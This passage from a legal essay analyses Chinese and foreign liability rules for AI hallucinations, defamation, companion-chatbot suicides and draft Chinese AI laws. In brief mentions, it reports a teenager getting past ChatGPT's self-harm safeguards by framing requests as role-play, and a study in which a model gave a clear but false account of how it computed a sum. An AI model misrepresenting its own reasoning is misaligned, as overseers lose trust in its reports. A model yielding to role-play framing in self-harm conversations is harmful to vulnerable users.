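Hong Wu makes the most general case for fault-based liability. Wu distinguishes legal risk from danger and argues that the label "high-risk" is not enough to justify strict liability. Fault lets a court examine what each party did, which matters when a developer, a provider and a user have all contributed to the harm. It can also deal with very different kinds of loss. Wu would also limit the use of presumed fault. To help victims prove their claims, Wu would combine transparency duties with procedural rules that make companies disclose evidence. Wu would exempt non-commercial, fully open-source systems from liability, even though openness may make them easier to misuse.

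If providers were strictly liable for every false sentence, their cheapest protection could be to refuse to answer questions about people, medicine or law. The Xihua University article warns that duties of care that are too heavy can have a similar effect, and that duties that are too light let providers escape responsibility.

Xu Wei, by contrast, argued for strict liability in a 2024 article. The best argument for it is that under a fault rule, victims bear the losses from errors that remain after a provider has taken reasonable care, and these may be most of the errors in the case of hallucinations. Unlike the victim, the provider knows that its model will invent some facts, can estimate how often, earns money from the service and can spread the cost of compensation over all its users. Wu's disclosure rules would make carelessness easier to prove, but they would not help someone harmed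 by a careful company.

The answer may depend on who the victim is. Liang chose to use the app, had read or could have read the warnings, and could check the university's website. A person about whom the app invents a criminal record has made no such choice and may not know the statement exists. Leaving that person with the loss is harder to justify. Presumed fault is a possible compromise, and Zhu proposes it where the defendant handled personal information. Two drafts of an AI law by Chinese scholars would also presume fault, one of them only for critical AI systems.

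### The lawyer whom Baidu's AI called a convict

On 25 September 2024, Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing, found that Baidu, China's largest search engine, linked his name with words such as "sentenced" in its search suggestions. Its "AI smart answer" then falsely stated that he had received a three-year prison sentence, beside a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe. Li sent Baidu a lawyer's letter and complained repeatedly through its hotline and a Beijing government hotline, but the claim never completely disappeared. Legal Daily's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026) reports that he sued for deletion of the claim, an apology on Baidu's home page for eight months, 150,000 yuan for lost working time, and damages for emotional harm.

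The courts found that the statement was clearly about Li and was bound to lower his standing, and that Baidu was at fault. They rejected Baidu's argument that hallucinations were unforeseeable accidents of an early technology and that a neutral technology provider should not have to pay for them. The Nanjing Intermediate People's Court upheld Baidu's liability on appeal, though MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) notes that the court did not impose strict liability. OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026) reports that the remedy was an apology.

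Baidu's argument about foreseeability might have worked for the first false answer. It was weak after Li complained, because Baidu then knew what its system was producing about him. The case therefore doesn't settle whether a provider is liable when it has had no warning.

Li received no money because the technology was at an early stage and Baidu had taken steps to correct the problem. Those reasons are unconvincing. The state of the technology helps a court decide whether a company was careless, but once the court has found carelessness, the newness of the technology doesn't reduce the victim's past losses. A lack of proof that Li had lost work would have been a better reason to deny compensation.

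NetEase's *“AI智能回答”误称律师“获刑三年”被认定侵权* (September 2026) reported that Li had received a written apology and that the AI now seemed to block his name. Blocking a name reliably prevents false statements about the person, but it also prevents true ones, which hurts a lawyer who wants clients to find him.

### Cheng Xiao on reputation

Cheng Xiao's *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任* (2026) is the most detailed Chinese analysis of such cases. Cheng, who teaches at Tsinghua, argues that a model's output is the provider's own act. The AI has no legal personality and no property to pay with. The provider does more than carry other people's words, because developers shape the model's output through the data, the people who label it and the design of the training. In Cheng's view, the notice rule should therefore not apply. Cheng's position is closer to that of the Guangzhou court in the Ultraman cases than to that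 of the Hangzhou court.

For Cheng, the provider is liable only if someone other than the victim learned of the statement, because reputation consists of what others think. If a user asks whether an actor evaded tax and is falsely told yes, that one reader is enough. If only the actor asks and reads the answer, Cheng would normally find no publication. Some American scholars would infer that other users had seen the answer too. Cheng replies that answers vary with the wording of the question and that developers keep changing their systems, but makes an exception where others have probably seen the statement, for example because the person is famous. Someone who spreads a false answer about themselves cannot then hold the provider responsible.

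The statement must also be false and damaging. If a chatbot calls a professor an associate professor, the mistake does not lower the professor's standing, though the professor can demand a correction under Article 46 of the Personal Information Protection Law. Whether the output is a statement of fact also depends on what the user asked for. Cheng borrows an American example about a man called Brian Lee. If a user asks what crimes Lee has committed and the model invents a robbery, the answer is a false statement of fact, whereas a robbery in a story the user asked for is fiction. A request for facts to support the claim that Lee committed a robbery on a particular evening falls between the two, because the user may believe the claim or may want help making something up.

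On Cheng's reading of Article 995 of the Civil Code, a victim can require the provider to stop the harm without proving fault. Damages require fault. A provider is negligent if it breaches a statutory duty meant to keep output accurate. If the provider has complied, or no such duty exists, the court asks whether the provider could have prevented the error with the technology of the time.

Cheng's most practical proposal is to judge providers differently depending on whether web search is on. When search is off, the model relies on what it learned in training, and a court should consider how hard hallucinations are to eliminate. When search is on, the provider resembles a newspaper repeating someone else's report and must make reasonable checks. A working link to a page that supports the statement is enough, even if the page is wrong, because nobody can verify the whole internet. The provider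 is at fault if the link is invented or the statement appears in no source the system could have found.

This test is easy to apply and puts the burden where providers have the most control. But it should matter whether the linked page supports the answer. A model might link to a genuine report about a lawyer who defended a fraudster and add the false claim that the lawyer committed the fraud.

Cheng also commented on Liang's case for the newspaper, and the comment is hard to reconcile with the article. Cheng told the newspaper that the duty to keep out illegal content is a duty of result, so a provider is at fault as soon as such content appears, while accuracy requires only reasonable efforts. The article treats all of the provider's statutory duties as duties of reasonable effort. A false criminal record could count as either inaccurate or illegal content. It is inaccurate, like the information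 about the campus, but the Interim Measures also forbid harming people's reputations. If a court treated it as illegal content, the victim would hardly need to prove anything about the provider's conduct, and fault liability would come close to strict liability.

### One false conviction under three proposals

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about a dentist named Lin, with web search switched off. The chatbot falsely says that Lin was convicted of insurance fraud. The patient cancels an appointment and posts a screenshot in a neighbourhood chat group, and two other patients then cancel. Lin complains, and the next day the provider blocks the answer. It finds in its logs that three more users had received it. Nobody can establish why the model produced it.

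| | Who must prove fault or care | What Lin would probably get |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng | Lin must prove fault | An order to stop, but damages only if the provider broke a statutory duty or ignored an available safeguard |
| Zhu | The provider must prove that it was not at fault, if it handled Lin's personal information; otherwise Lin must prove fault | Damages, unless the provider can prove enough care |
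| Xu Wei | Left open in the 2025 article, which assumes that the provider is liable | A modest sum, and a correction sent to the four users who received the answer |

The difference between Cheng and Zhu matters most in a case like this, where the cause is unknown. If the evidence is evenly balanced, Lin loses under Cheng's approach and the provider loses under Zhu's. Zhu's presumption rests on Article 69 of the Personal Information Protection Law, so it applies only if a court finds that a company handles personal information when its model makes up a fact about someone. Cheng's view of the professor's case supports that finding, because the right to a correction is a right against companies that handle personal information. Lin could then sue over the false information as well as over reputation and gain the easier burden of proof.

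If the chatbot had been using web search and no page mentioned a conviction, Cheng would also find fault, and the two approaches would lead to the same result. The results might differ again if only Lin had seen the answer. Cheng would normally reject a reputation claim, but a claim about false personal information might survive because it does not depend on what other people think.

Zhu's proposal to share the cost between provider and user might apply if the patient had asked for proof that Lin was a fraudster, since that request may have prompted the chatbot's answer. Zhu bases the proposal on an analogy with Article 1254 of the Civil Code. When something thrown from a block of flats harms someone and investigators cannot identify who threw it, the residents who might have done so share the victim's compensation, unless they can prove they did not. This rule helps victims but makes some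 innocent people pay. It should seldom be necessary with a chatbot, because the conversation record usually shows what the user asked.

Xu Wei asks what the victim should receive once the provider is liable. Harm to reputation depends on whether readers believed the answer, which is hard for Lin to show. Xu would treat the false statement as initial evidence of harm and leave the provider to rebut it, for example by pointing to the warnings on its screen. Damages would be low, for the same reasons as in copyright cases. Lin would normally receive neither damages for emotional harm, which require serious distress, nor an apology, which Xu thinks suits deliberate wrongs. Xu would treat a provider that ignored a complaint more harshly.

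In the Baidu case, Li received an apology, which Xu considers unsuitable, but no payment, although Xu would allow a modest one. Li's repeated complaints may explain the apology, but they make the lack of payment harder to understand.

Xu would make the provider send corrections to the users who saw the false statement, which repairs the person's reputation among those who may have believed it. A provider that keeps conversation logs may be able to do this cheaply. If privacy rules prevent the provider from searching its logs, Xu would accept a notice on its website. The notice is a poor substitute because the patient who cancelled is unlikely to read it, and it could spread the rumour to people who had never heard it.

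The proposal is weakest in how it treats the chat group. Xu would exclude losses caused by users passing on a false statement, because Article 1175 makes third parties liable for the harm they cause. Lin would have to recover the loss of the two other patients from the patient who posted the screenshot. But that patient may have believed the answer and posted it as a warning. A court might then find no fault, and Lin would recover nothing. People commonly share alarming answers about a local dentist, and a provider can foresee this.

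Xu recognises that low awards will not change providers' behaviour. A model may cause slight harm to many people, few of whom will sue, so Xu expects administrative penalties to provide most of the deterrence. Xu also suggests fixed sums for people who cannot prove a loss, citing Taiwan's personal data law, which set a range of 500 to 20,000 New Taiwan dollars per person for each incident. A fixed sum would help Lin, who cannot identify the patients who never called.

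### Defamation claims in America and Germany

Cheng discusses the best-known American case, *Walters v. OpenAI*. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued after ChatGPT stated that he had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. A Georgia state court decided the case in May 2025, though Cheng attributes the decision to a federal court. ChatGPT gave the statement to a journalist, Frederick Riehl, who had asked it to summarise a lawsuit, whereas Cheng supposes that only Walters saw it. The case is therefore a poor example of a victim reading a falsehood about himself in private.

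OpenAI won because the court found that Riehl could not reasonably have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had shown him warnings about its limitations, and he soon confirmed that the accusation was false and never published it. Walters also failed to show that OpenAI was negligent or that he had suffered any loss. The court observed that if releasing a model known to make mistakes were itself negligent, developers would be liable no matter how careful they were.

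The reasoning in Walters's case is very close to the Hangzhou court's. Both courts relied on warnings and on the company's efforts to reduce errors, and neither claimant could prove a loss. But warnings are a better answer to Liang's claim than to Walters's, because Liang could protect himself by heeding them, while Walters depended on someone else to heed them.

Other American claims have stronger evidence of harm. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* (2026) describes a suit by Wolf River Electric, a solar company, over an AI platform's false statement that Minnesota's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales. The company says customers ended their contracts after seeing the statement. The activist Robby Starbuck sued over a chatbot's claim that he had taken part in the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and settled within four months.

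American defendants may also try to rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content that others provide. Cheng reports that American scholars disagree about whether it covers generated text. Protection is most plausible when a system quotes a web page directly and least plausible when the model writes something new. The difficult case is a system that searches the web and then adds made-up content, much as it is in Cheng's proposal.

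A Munich court has taken a view similar to Cheng's. In 2026 it issued a temporary injunction against Google over AI summaries that falsely linked two local publishers to scams, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). The court held Google directly responsible for the summaries, which appeared when people searched for the publishers' names with the word "scam". An injunction only stops further publication, so the ruling is closest to the claim that Cheng would allow without proof of fault.

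### The EU's new product liability rules

Unlike the Hangzhou court, the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. As in China, liability for defective products is strict.

The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. Hong Wu also wants disclosure, but to support fault liability. Under the directive, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone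 to discover the defect, unless national law removes that defence. This would be hard to argue for hallucinations, because developers know about them.

Yet the directive would not have helped Liang. It compensates death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss or corruption of private data. It does not cover purely economic loss or damage to reputation like Lin's. The preamble adds that information is not a product, so a claimant would have to blame the software rather than the content of a text. A European claimant harmed by a false statement about a deadline, campus or conviction therefore still depends largely on contract, data protection and national tort law. Classifying AI as a product matters when a chatbot contributes to bodily or psychological injury.

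### The companion cases

American courts have begun to consider that kind of injury. *我们还是理性人吗？* ("Are we still rational people?"), a Fudan University report by Xin Yanyan and colleagues (2026), examines two lawsuits by parents whose teenage sons died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died in February 2024. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son Adam died in April 2025.

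Neither case is mainly about hallucination. Garcia's complaint attacked the app's design. The app imitated a messaging service, showed signs that someone was typing, copied human hesitation, and had characters that claimed to be real people. The complaint also alleged that the company had no effective system to recognise and respond to users who talked about suicide.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution, and she allowed product liability claims to proceed. The companies settled this and four related cases in January 2026.

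In her order, Conway treated the Character.AI app as a product only so far as the claims concerned defects in its design, not the ideas expressed in it. She was deciding whether the case could continue, so she did not find that the app was defective. Xin and colleagues go too far when they read the order as a finding that Character.AI is a product and not a service. They also call the settlement a judicial precedent for holding a platform responsible, but a settlement creates no precedent. Their report suggests that the order narrowed Section 230, but Character.AI had not based its motion on that law.

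On a narrower reading, the order is compatible with the Hangzhou judgment. Liang complained that a statement was untrue, while Garcia complained that the company had designed the app dangerously. A Chinese family could accept that generated information is a service and still argue that a companion app is a defective product if it lacks age checks or a response to suicidal messages. The argument might fail because the Hangzhou court gave general reasons for calling generative AI a service. The family would then rely on fault and on the higher standard the court suggested for emotional companionship. Xu Wei, who also cites the Garcia case, would normally apply product liability only when generative AI is part of a physical device such as a humanoid robot.

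The Raine case is more useful on fault, because the complaint concerns what OpenAI knew. It alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that no effective intervention followed. It also alleges that ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted material outright, but from 2025 was only required to take care in conversations about self-harm. If a court accepted these claims, OpenAI would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. OpenAI replies that Adam got around its safeguards, for example by presenting his messages as role-play, and that he had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT. The case had not reached trial when the Fudan report appeared in July 2026, so the report's account of the facts comes largely from the parents' complaint.

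Xin and colleagues mainly criticize laws that rely on telling users they are talking to AI. New York requires companion apps to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. California requires similar reminders for children and lets injured people sue for the greater of their actual loss or 1,000 dollars per violation. Xin and colleagues argue that these notices assume a rational user who will act on them. Someone who has become emotionally dependent on a chatbot may know it is software and still follow what it says. They propose that companies watch for signs of dependence as a relationship develops and build in interruptions that give users time to think.

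This is a serious objection to the weight the Hangzhou court gave to warnings. A notice that answers may be inaccurate was reasonable protection for Liang, who argued with the app and looked up the facts, but it would do little for a lonely 14-year-old in the middle of the night. A court that asked only whether the notice was prominent would miss the provider's more important failure.

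## Draft AI laws written by Chinese scholars

In Chinese law, only a statute can presume fault or impose strict liability, so scholars who want either rule for AI have to persuade the legislature to enact it. Two groups have written complete drafts of an AI law, neither with legal force, to show what the legislature could pass.

Chinese academics often publish complete bills, usually labelled "scholars' draft" (学者建议稿) or "expert draft" (专家建议稿). In the early 2000s, Liang Huixing of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Wang Liming of Renmin University each led a team that drafted an entire civil code. The legislature adopted an official civil code in 2020. Zhou Hanhua, also at the academy, published a draft law on personal information in 2006, fifteen years before the official statute. In the United States, the Uniform Law Commission also drafts model laws, but state governments appoint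 its members. A complete bill is harder to write than an article, because the drafters must choose a rule for every party and make the rules fit together.

### The Model Law and the Scholars' Proposal

Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the academy, leads the research project on AI ethics and regulation that produced the Model Law (人工智能示范法). DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) is an English translation of the first version, from August 2023. The draft's main regulatory tool is a negative list. Companies would need a permit to develop or provide anything on the list and would only have to file information about everything else.

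The Scholars' Proposal, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), followed in March 2024. Its seven drafters came from six universities and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law, one of the leading drafters, was one of two Chinese experts on a United Nations advisory body on AI, according to Global Times. The Proposal places its heaviest duties on "critical AI" (关键人工智能). This category covers AI in critical infrastructure, AI that significantly affects people's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other companies build) above a certain size.

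### The liability articles

| Question | Model Law | Scholars' Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| When are developers and providers liable? | When they breach the law's duties and cause damage (1.0, Article 66) | Providers are liable when they breach the law's duties and cause damage (Article 85) |
| Who proves fault? | The developer or provider must prove that it was not at fault (1.0, Article 66) | The provider must prove this, but only for critical AI (Article 85) |
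| When are users liable? | No separate rule in 1.0 | When at fault; a developer or provider in breach is liable too (Article 86) |
| Free and open-source AI | No exemption in 1.0; conditional exemptions later (3.0, Article 83) | Outside the law (Article 95) |
| Insurance | No rule in 1.0 | Voluntary, but victims can claim from the insurer (Articles 26 and 91) |
| Companies with effective compliance systems | Relief from administrative and criminal penalties (1.0, Article 69) | Relief from the same penalties (Article 93) |

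Article 66 of the Model Law closely follows Article 69 of the Personal Information Protection Law. Both presume fault, and both measure compensation by the victim's loss or the company's gain. If the court can establish neither amount, it sets the sum itself. The drafters took a rule that now covers only mishandled personal information and applied it to AI in general.

Article 66 applies when a company "fails to fulfill their obligations under this Law", but it is unclear who must prove that failure. If the victim must, the presumption helps the victim little, because a victim who can prove that a company skipped its safety tests has already mostly proved that it was careless. The Proposal's rule for critical AI avoids this problem because it does not mention a breach.

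The Proposal's weakness is how it defines critical AI. A shop's chatbot running on a very large model might count as critical because of the model's size, even if it only answers questions about refunds. A small model that screens tenants might not count as critical unless a court accepted that being refused a flat seriously affects someone's dignity.

When harm involves a chain of companies, the Proposal mostly holds the one nearest the victim responsible. Under Article 90, whoever builds on a foundation model is liable if they use it to break the law. The model's provider is jointly liable only if it knew or should have known of the illegal activity and did nothing, and an open-source provider is not jointly liable even then. In *人工智能法* (Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues, 2024), a symposium in Beihang University's social science journal, Cheng Ying, one of the Proposal's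 drafters, complains that current rules put too much liability on service providers, which have little control over the technology. Article 90 does little to address this complaint, because a company that rents a model is one of these service providers.

Article 87 adapts the Civil Code's notice rule to generative AI and lists blocking prompts among the measures a provider might have to take. Article 89 would allow punitive damages when a company knows of a significant safety risk, does nothing, and the circumstances are serious. This goes beyond the Civil Code's rule on defective products, which allows punitive damages only for death or serious harm to health.

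The two projects protect open-source developers in different ways. Under Article 95 of the Proposal, the AI law would not apply to free and open-source AI, but the Civil Code would, so a careless developer could still be liable to someone who proved fault. Version 3.0 of the Model Law, quoted in Kazeeva's *Perspectives for Open Source AI* (2026), contains a stronger exemption. Anyone who supplies free, open-source code modules and clearly discloses their functions and risks "shall not bear legal liability". Those who release a whole AI system may have their liability reduced or waived if they can show that they meet national compliance standards and have taken safety measures.

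Han Xuzhi, another drafter of the Proposal, argues in the Beihang symposium that the exclusion is justified because an open-source provider cannot effectively control what others do with its model. This is a good reason to excuse the provider for a stranger's misuse, but not for a fault that was already in the model when it was released. *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* (2024), an article on updating product liability for AI, treats a separate open-source defence as unnecessary.

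The Proposal's insurance rules borrow from the law on road accidents. The insurer pays first, and the wrongdoer covers any shortfall. The insurer could also inspect a company's safety and raise the premium or end the contract if the company neglected safety. Motor insurance works well for victims because every driver must have it, but under the Proposal the state only encourages AI companies to insure themselves. The companies least able to pay compensation may be the least likely to buy a policy.

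Under both drafts, a company with a good compliance system may avoid a fine or prosecution, but it cannot refuse to pay compensation just because it has such a system. Records of careful testing would still help it prove that it was not at fault.

### How the Model Law changed

According to Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023), the academy's team issued an interim version 1.1 in September 2023. Version 2.0 followed on 16 April 2024. The academy launched it at a conference with the Internet Society of China and several universities, and planned English, French and Spanish translations, according to Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024).

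Most of the changes in version 2.0 favoured developers. Version 1.0 required every provider outside the negative list to file with the authorities within ten working days of launching a product. In the Beihang symposium, Zhou Hui explains that version 2.0 requires filing only above a certain number of users and exempts research and development outside the list. Version 2.0 also eases the duties to protect personal information when companies develop foundation models, offers tax relief for spending on safety, and proposes special zones where cities would have more freedom to govern AI. It introduced the open-source exemptions as well, whereas version 1.0 had only encouraged open-source platforms and communities.

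*The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, was published in a multilingual edition in June 2025. It adds a definition of open-source AI that requires developers to give access to the model's weights and, depending on the technology, to suitable information about training data or safety. It also lets developers of open-source foundation models train on lawfully obtained works without permission or payment, unless the copyright owner has expressly objected.

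Zhou and colleagues say that version 3.0 introduces a safe harbour for generative AI, meant partly for cases where causation is uncertain or many parties contributed. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) describes the change as strengthening an existing rule, and says the update also makes recommendations on medical and financial AI. Other additions protect whistleblowers and give users rights. Between 2023 and 2025, the project moved from a general presumption against companies towards specific excuses for them, although the new user rights go against this trend.

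### A medical chatbot's wrong dosage

Suppose a company offers a medical chatbot that runs on another firm's model. A parent asks how much paracetamol to give a 10-kilogram child. The correct dose is about 150 milligrams, but the chatbot misplaces the decimal point and recommends 1,500. After several doses, the child has liver damage.

Today the parents would have to prove that the company was careless, although the Hangzhou Internet Court expects more of specialised healthcare services than of general chatbots. Under version 1.0 of the Model Law, the parents could sue both the chatbot's provider and the model's developer. They might rely on Article 33, which requires safety tests before launch, or Article 38, which requires providers to identify and control risks. Unless the court first demanded proof of a breach, the provider would have to show, for instance, that it had tested the chatbot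 on common medicines and checked every recommended dose against a medical table.

Under the Proposal, the chatbot appears to be critical AI because a wrong dose can kill. The provider might argue that regulators identify and announce critical AI under Article 62, and that they had never listed this chatbot. A court could respond that Article 50 defines critical AI by its effect on people's lives and does not mention a list. If the presumption applied and the evidence were evenly balanced, the parents would win.

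The model's developer would be harder to hold liable. Article 85 makes only providers liable, and a misplaced decimal point is not obviously one of the "illegal activities" that would make a foundation model's provider jointly liable under Article 90. If the developer had released the model free and open-source, the Proposal would not apply to it, while version 3.0 of the Model Law could waive its liability if it had taken the required precautions. The company selling the chatbot could hardly use either exemption, since its service is commercial.

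Liability also depends on who read the answer. Article 72 of the Proposal allows medical services to use AI decisions only for reference. If a nurse had copied the dose without checking it, the hospital would be a user at fault, and the provider would bear its own share if it had breached its duties. If the provider was insured, the family could claim from its insurer. If the provider had known about the decimal errors and ignored them, the family could also ask for punitive damages.

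Neither version 1.0 nor the Proposal presumes causation. Here the conversation record and the hospital's blood tests would probably be enough to prove it, though they might not be if the child already had a liver disease. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts presume, once a claimant had proved fault, that the fault caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the directive. Combining the directive with a Chinese-style presumption of fault would have helped claimants most, because courts could then have presumed both the fault and its link to the output.

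Some scholars would give the child more protection. *人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计* (2024), an article on liability for AI applications, proposes strict liability for high-risk AI, presumed fault for limited-risk AI and ordinary fault for the rest. Under strict liability, the family would win even if the company had tested the chatbot thoroughly and the error was extremely unusual.

Xu Rongling (2025), in *人工智能侵权立法中的归责逻辑冲突与矫正*, objects that risk tiers belong to administrative law and that tort liability should depend on the kind of right harmed. The objection has some merit. The child's liver deserves the same protection whichever tier a regulator chose for the chatbot, and one chatbot can cause both a bodily injury and a lost refund. But Chinese law already imposes strict tort liability for highly dangerous activities, such as handling explosives, so tying liability to a level of risk is less foreign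 to Chinese tort law than Xu suggests.

### Whether China needs a general AI law

None of the eight contributors to the Beihang symposium, subtitled "necessity and feasibility", thinks the law is unnecessary. This is unsurprising, since six of them had drafted the Scholars' Proposal and a seventh, Zhou Hui, leads work on the Model Law. They disagree about what the law should contain.

Yang Jianjun wants the AI law to name safety as a basic purpose. Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue say its primary aim should be to promote innovation, which they think legal scholars neglect. Cheng would keep the law general and leave matters such as liability for medical AI to separate legislation. Zheng Zhifeng similarly warns against expecting one statute to solve every problem, since even the Civil Code left gaps, and self-driving cars, face recognition and chatbots raise different questions. Zheng wants the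 AI law to state what is settled, leave the rest blank and refer to later statutes. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法*, also recommend a general law with sector-specific rules beneath it.

Zhou Hui gives the best argument for a statute, that the existing rules can do only a limited amount because they rank too low. No departmental rule could make the provider of the dosage chatbot prove that it took care. The legislature could, but a single article in the Civil Code would be enough. Some changes therefore need a statute, but not necessarily one about AI in general. In *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, Wang Yi (2026) argues for a dedicated AI law because rules scattered across many laws leave some matters unregulated and regulate others twice. Wang would organise this law around trust, which Wang thinks can reconcile efficiency, safety and innovation.

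Mei Xiaying of the University of International Business and Economics argues in *人工智能立法的基本问题* (2025) that the time has not fully come for a unified AI statute. Mei's reasons are that lawmakers have not finished changing how they think about the subject, that law can respond to technology only late and to a limited extent, and that such a statute needs new and systematic content. Mei would base the statute on two ideas, deep learning algorithms and the relationship between humans and machines. Mei thinks the current ideas of transparency, accountability and explainability do not yet form a coherent theory, and will not until someone opens the black box of how AI systems work.

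If Mei is right about that, a legislature should hesitate to enact a detailed duty to explain, but it can enact a rule on the burden of proof sooner. The parents in the dosage case do not need to know how the model misplaced a decimal point if the provider has to show what it did to catch such errors.

Sun Xiaoxia of Zhejiang University accepts that legislation is coming but objects to organising it around lists of risks. In *中國人工智能立法*, an essay in the June issue of the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, Sun (2026) splits the Chinese word for intelligence, 智能, into 能, what a system can do, and 智, how well it understands, judges and corrects itself. Sun argues that many dangers arise because a system's abilities exceed its judgment, and that they become serious when people use the system for a task (事) that needs judgment. The law should therefore fit the system's abilities, its judgment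 and the task. Sun adds that people tend to imagine bias, unemployment, leaks of private data and superintelligence arriving together, although several risks are less likely to occur together than any one of them alone.

Sun criticises the EU's AI Act for classifying systems by their field of use and paying too little attention to how capable they are. Yet Sun's own scheme also ends up dividing systems by field, into four groups. Courts and schools should put judgment before ability, finance and public administration should put fairness before efficiency, and media and industry may put efficiency first within limits. In medicine, driving and military uses, ability and judgment must both meet a hard standard, with strict liability and real-time monitoring. The dosage chatbot would face a tougher rule under this scheme than under version 1.0 or the Proposal.

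Judgment is hard to measure in practice. Sun suggests testing whether a system can reason, explain itself, apply knowledge in a new field and correct its own mistakes. Explanation is an unreliable test for a language model, since Anthropic's researchers found that a model could give a clear but false account of how it had added two numbers. A medical chatbot might pass by explaining its doses fluently, but a regulator would learn more by checking a thousand of those doses against a medical table.

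### Where legislation stands, and whether the drafts have mattered

As of December 2026, China still has no general AI law. The State Council's 2023 legislative plan listed a draft AI law among the bills it was preparing to submit to the legislature. Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) reported that the draft would go to the legislature's Standing Committee in 2024 and was not public. The 2025 plan no longer listed an AI law and referred more generally to legislation for AI's healthy development. In October 2025, the Standing Committee instead added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article supports research and calls for ethical rules and better risk monitoring, but does not address compensation.

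Official interest has since grown again. Sun wrote in June 2026 that China had committed to more research on AI legislation and to moving ahead with drafting. On 3 November the economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). Since the earlier plans led to no public draft, the announcement is better evidence that AI legislation is a priority than of when a law will appear. Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) recommends moving fast in small steps, which is roughly what the government has been doing.

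The evidence that the scholars' drafts influenced official texts is thin, and some of it concerns the drafters' positions. The introduction to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law* treats version 1.0 as an early sign of how some influential policy thinkers approached the task. In the same forum, Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which organised the translation, stresses that the draft is not a government document and expects a long process. Kazeeva is less careful and reads the Model Law's open-source exemptions as evidence of what China intends.

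Similar wording is weak evidence that the scholars' drafts influenced official rules. Article 48 of the Proposal distinguishes visible from invisible labels (显式标识 and 隐式标识), and the government's 2025 labelling measures use the same two terms. But a national standards committee had used nearly the same terms in an August 2023 guide, before the Proposal appeared. Other provisions in the drafts, such as the notice rule and the presumption of fault, were clearly borrowed from official texts.

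The drafts' influence on other scholars is easier to show. Liu and Ma, for example, take their definition of a user from version 3.0 of the Model Law. Official policy has so far differed from the drafts on the burden of proof. The Supreme People's Court, which consulted scholars on its 2026 Opinions, made ordinary fault the general rule. It could not have adopted either draft's presumption without a new statute.

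## The Supreme People's Court opinions of September 2026

The Supreme People's Court's *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), the Chinese text of the 2026 Opinions, contains 24 articles and took effect on 7 September 2026, the day the court issued it. The first two articles set out principles, and the rest deal with torts (nine), intellectual property (five), procedure and crime (four), and how courts should organise their work on AI cases (four). Besides chatbots and image generators, the articles cover using AI to piece together a stranger's private life from public posts, charging customers different prices by algorithm, and accidents in cars with driver assistance.

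### How the court wrote the document

The court set up a drafting group in 2025. According to Supreme People's Court Monitor, senior staff of the court's Research Office led the group, and the intellectual property division made a major contribution. The group studied foreign law, rulings in the court's case database and the questions about AI that came up most often on an official question-and-answer platform. It then consulted local courts, industry, government departments and selected scholars. Cao (2026) reported the project in April in *China’s supreme court drafts guidelines to tackle AI disputes*, but the public, including people harmed by AI, had no formal opportunity to comment on a draft.

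The court's adjudication committee, its highest decision-making body, went through the text line by line. As a result, according to Jiang Peishan (2026) in *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任*, published in the court's own newspaper, the drafters added protection for the dead, whose close relatives can sue over an unauthorised digital replica. They also added a separate article on crimes committed with AI and gave judges a duty to guide the parties in producing evidence.

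Jiang Peishan reports a view in the committee that judges should restrain companies' pursuit of profit and make them take more responsibility for safety. Shen Weixing, who directs an institute on AI and law at Tsinghua University, told the state broadcaster's programme 央视新闻, *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), that the most disputed point during drafting was whether rules would hold back technology and industry. The finished text addresses both concerns, though its general rule on liability favours the industry.

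### Fault as the general rule

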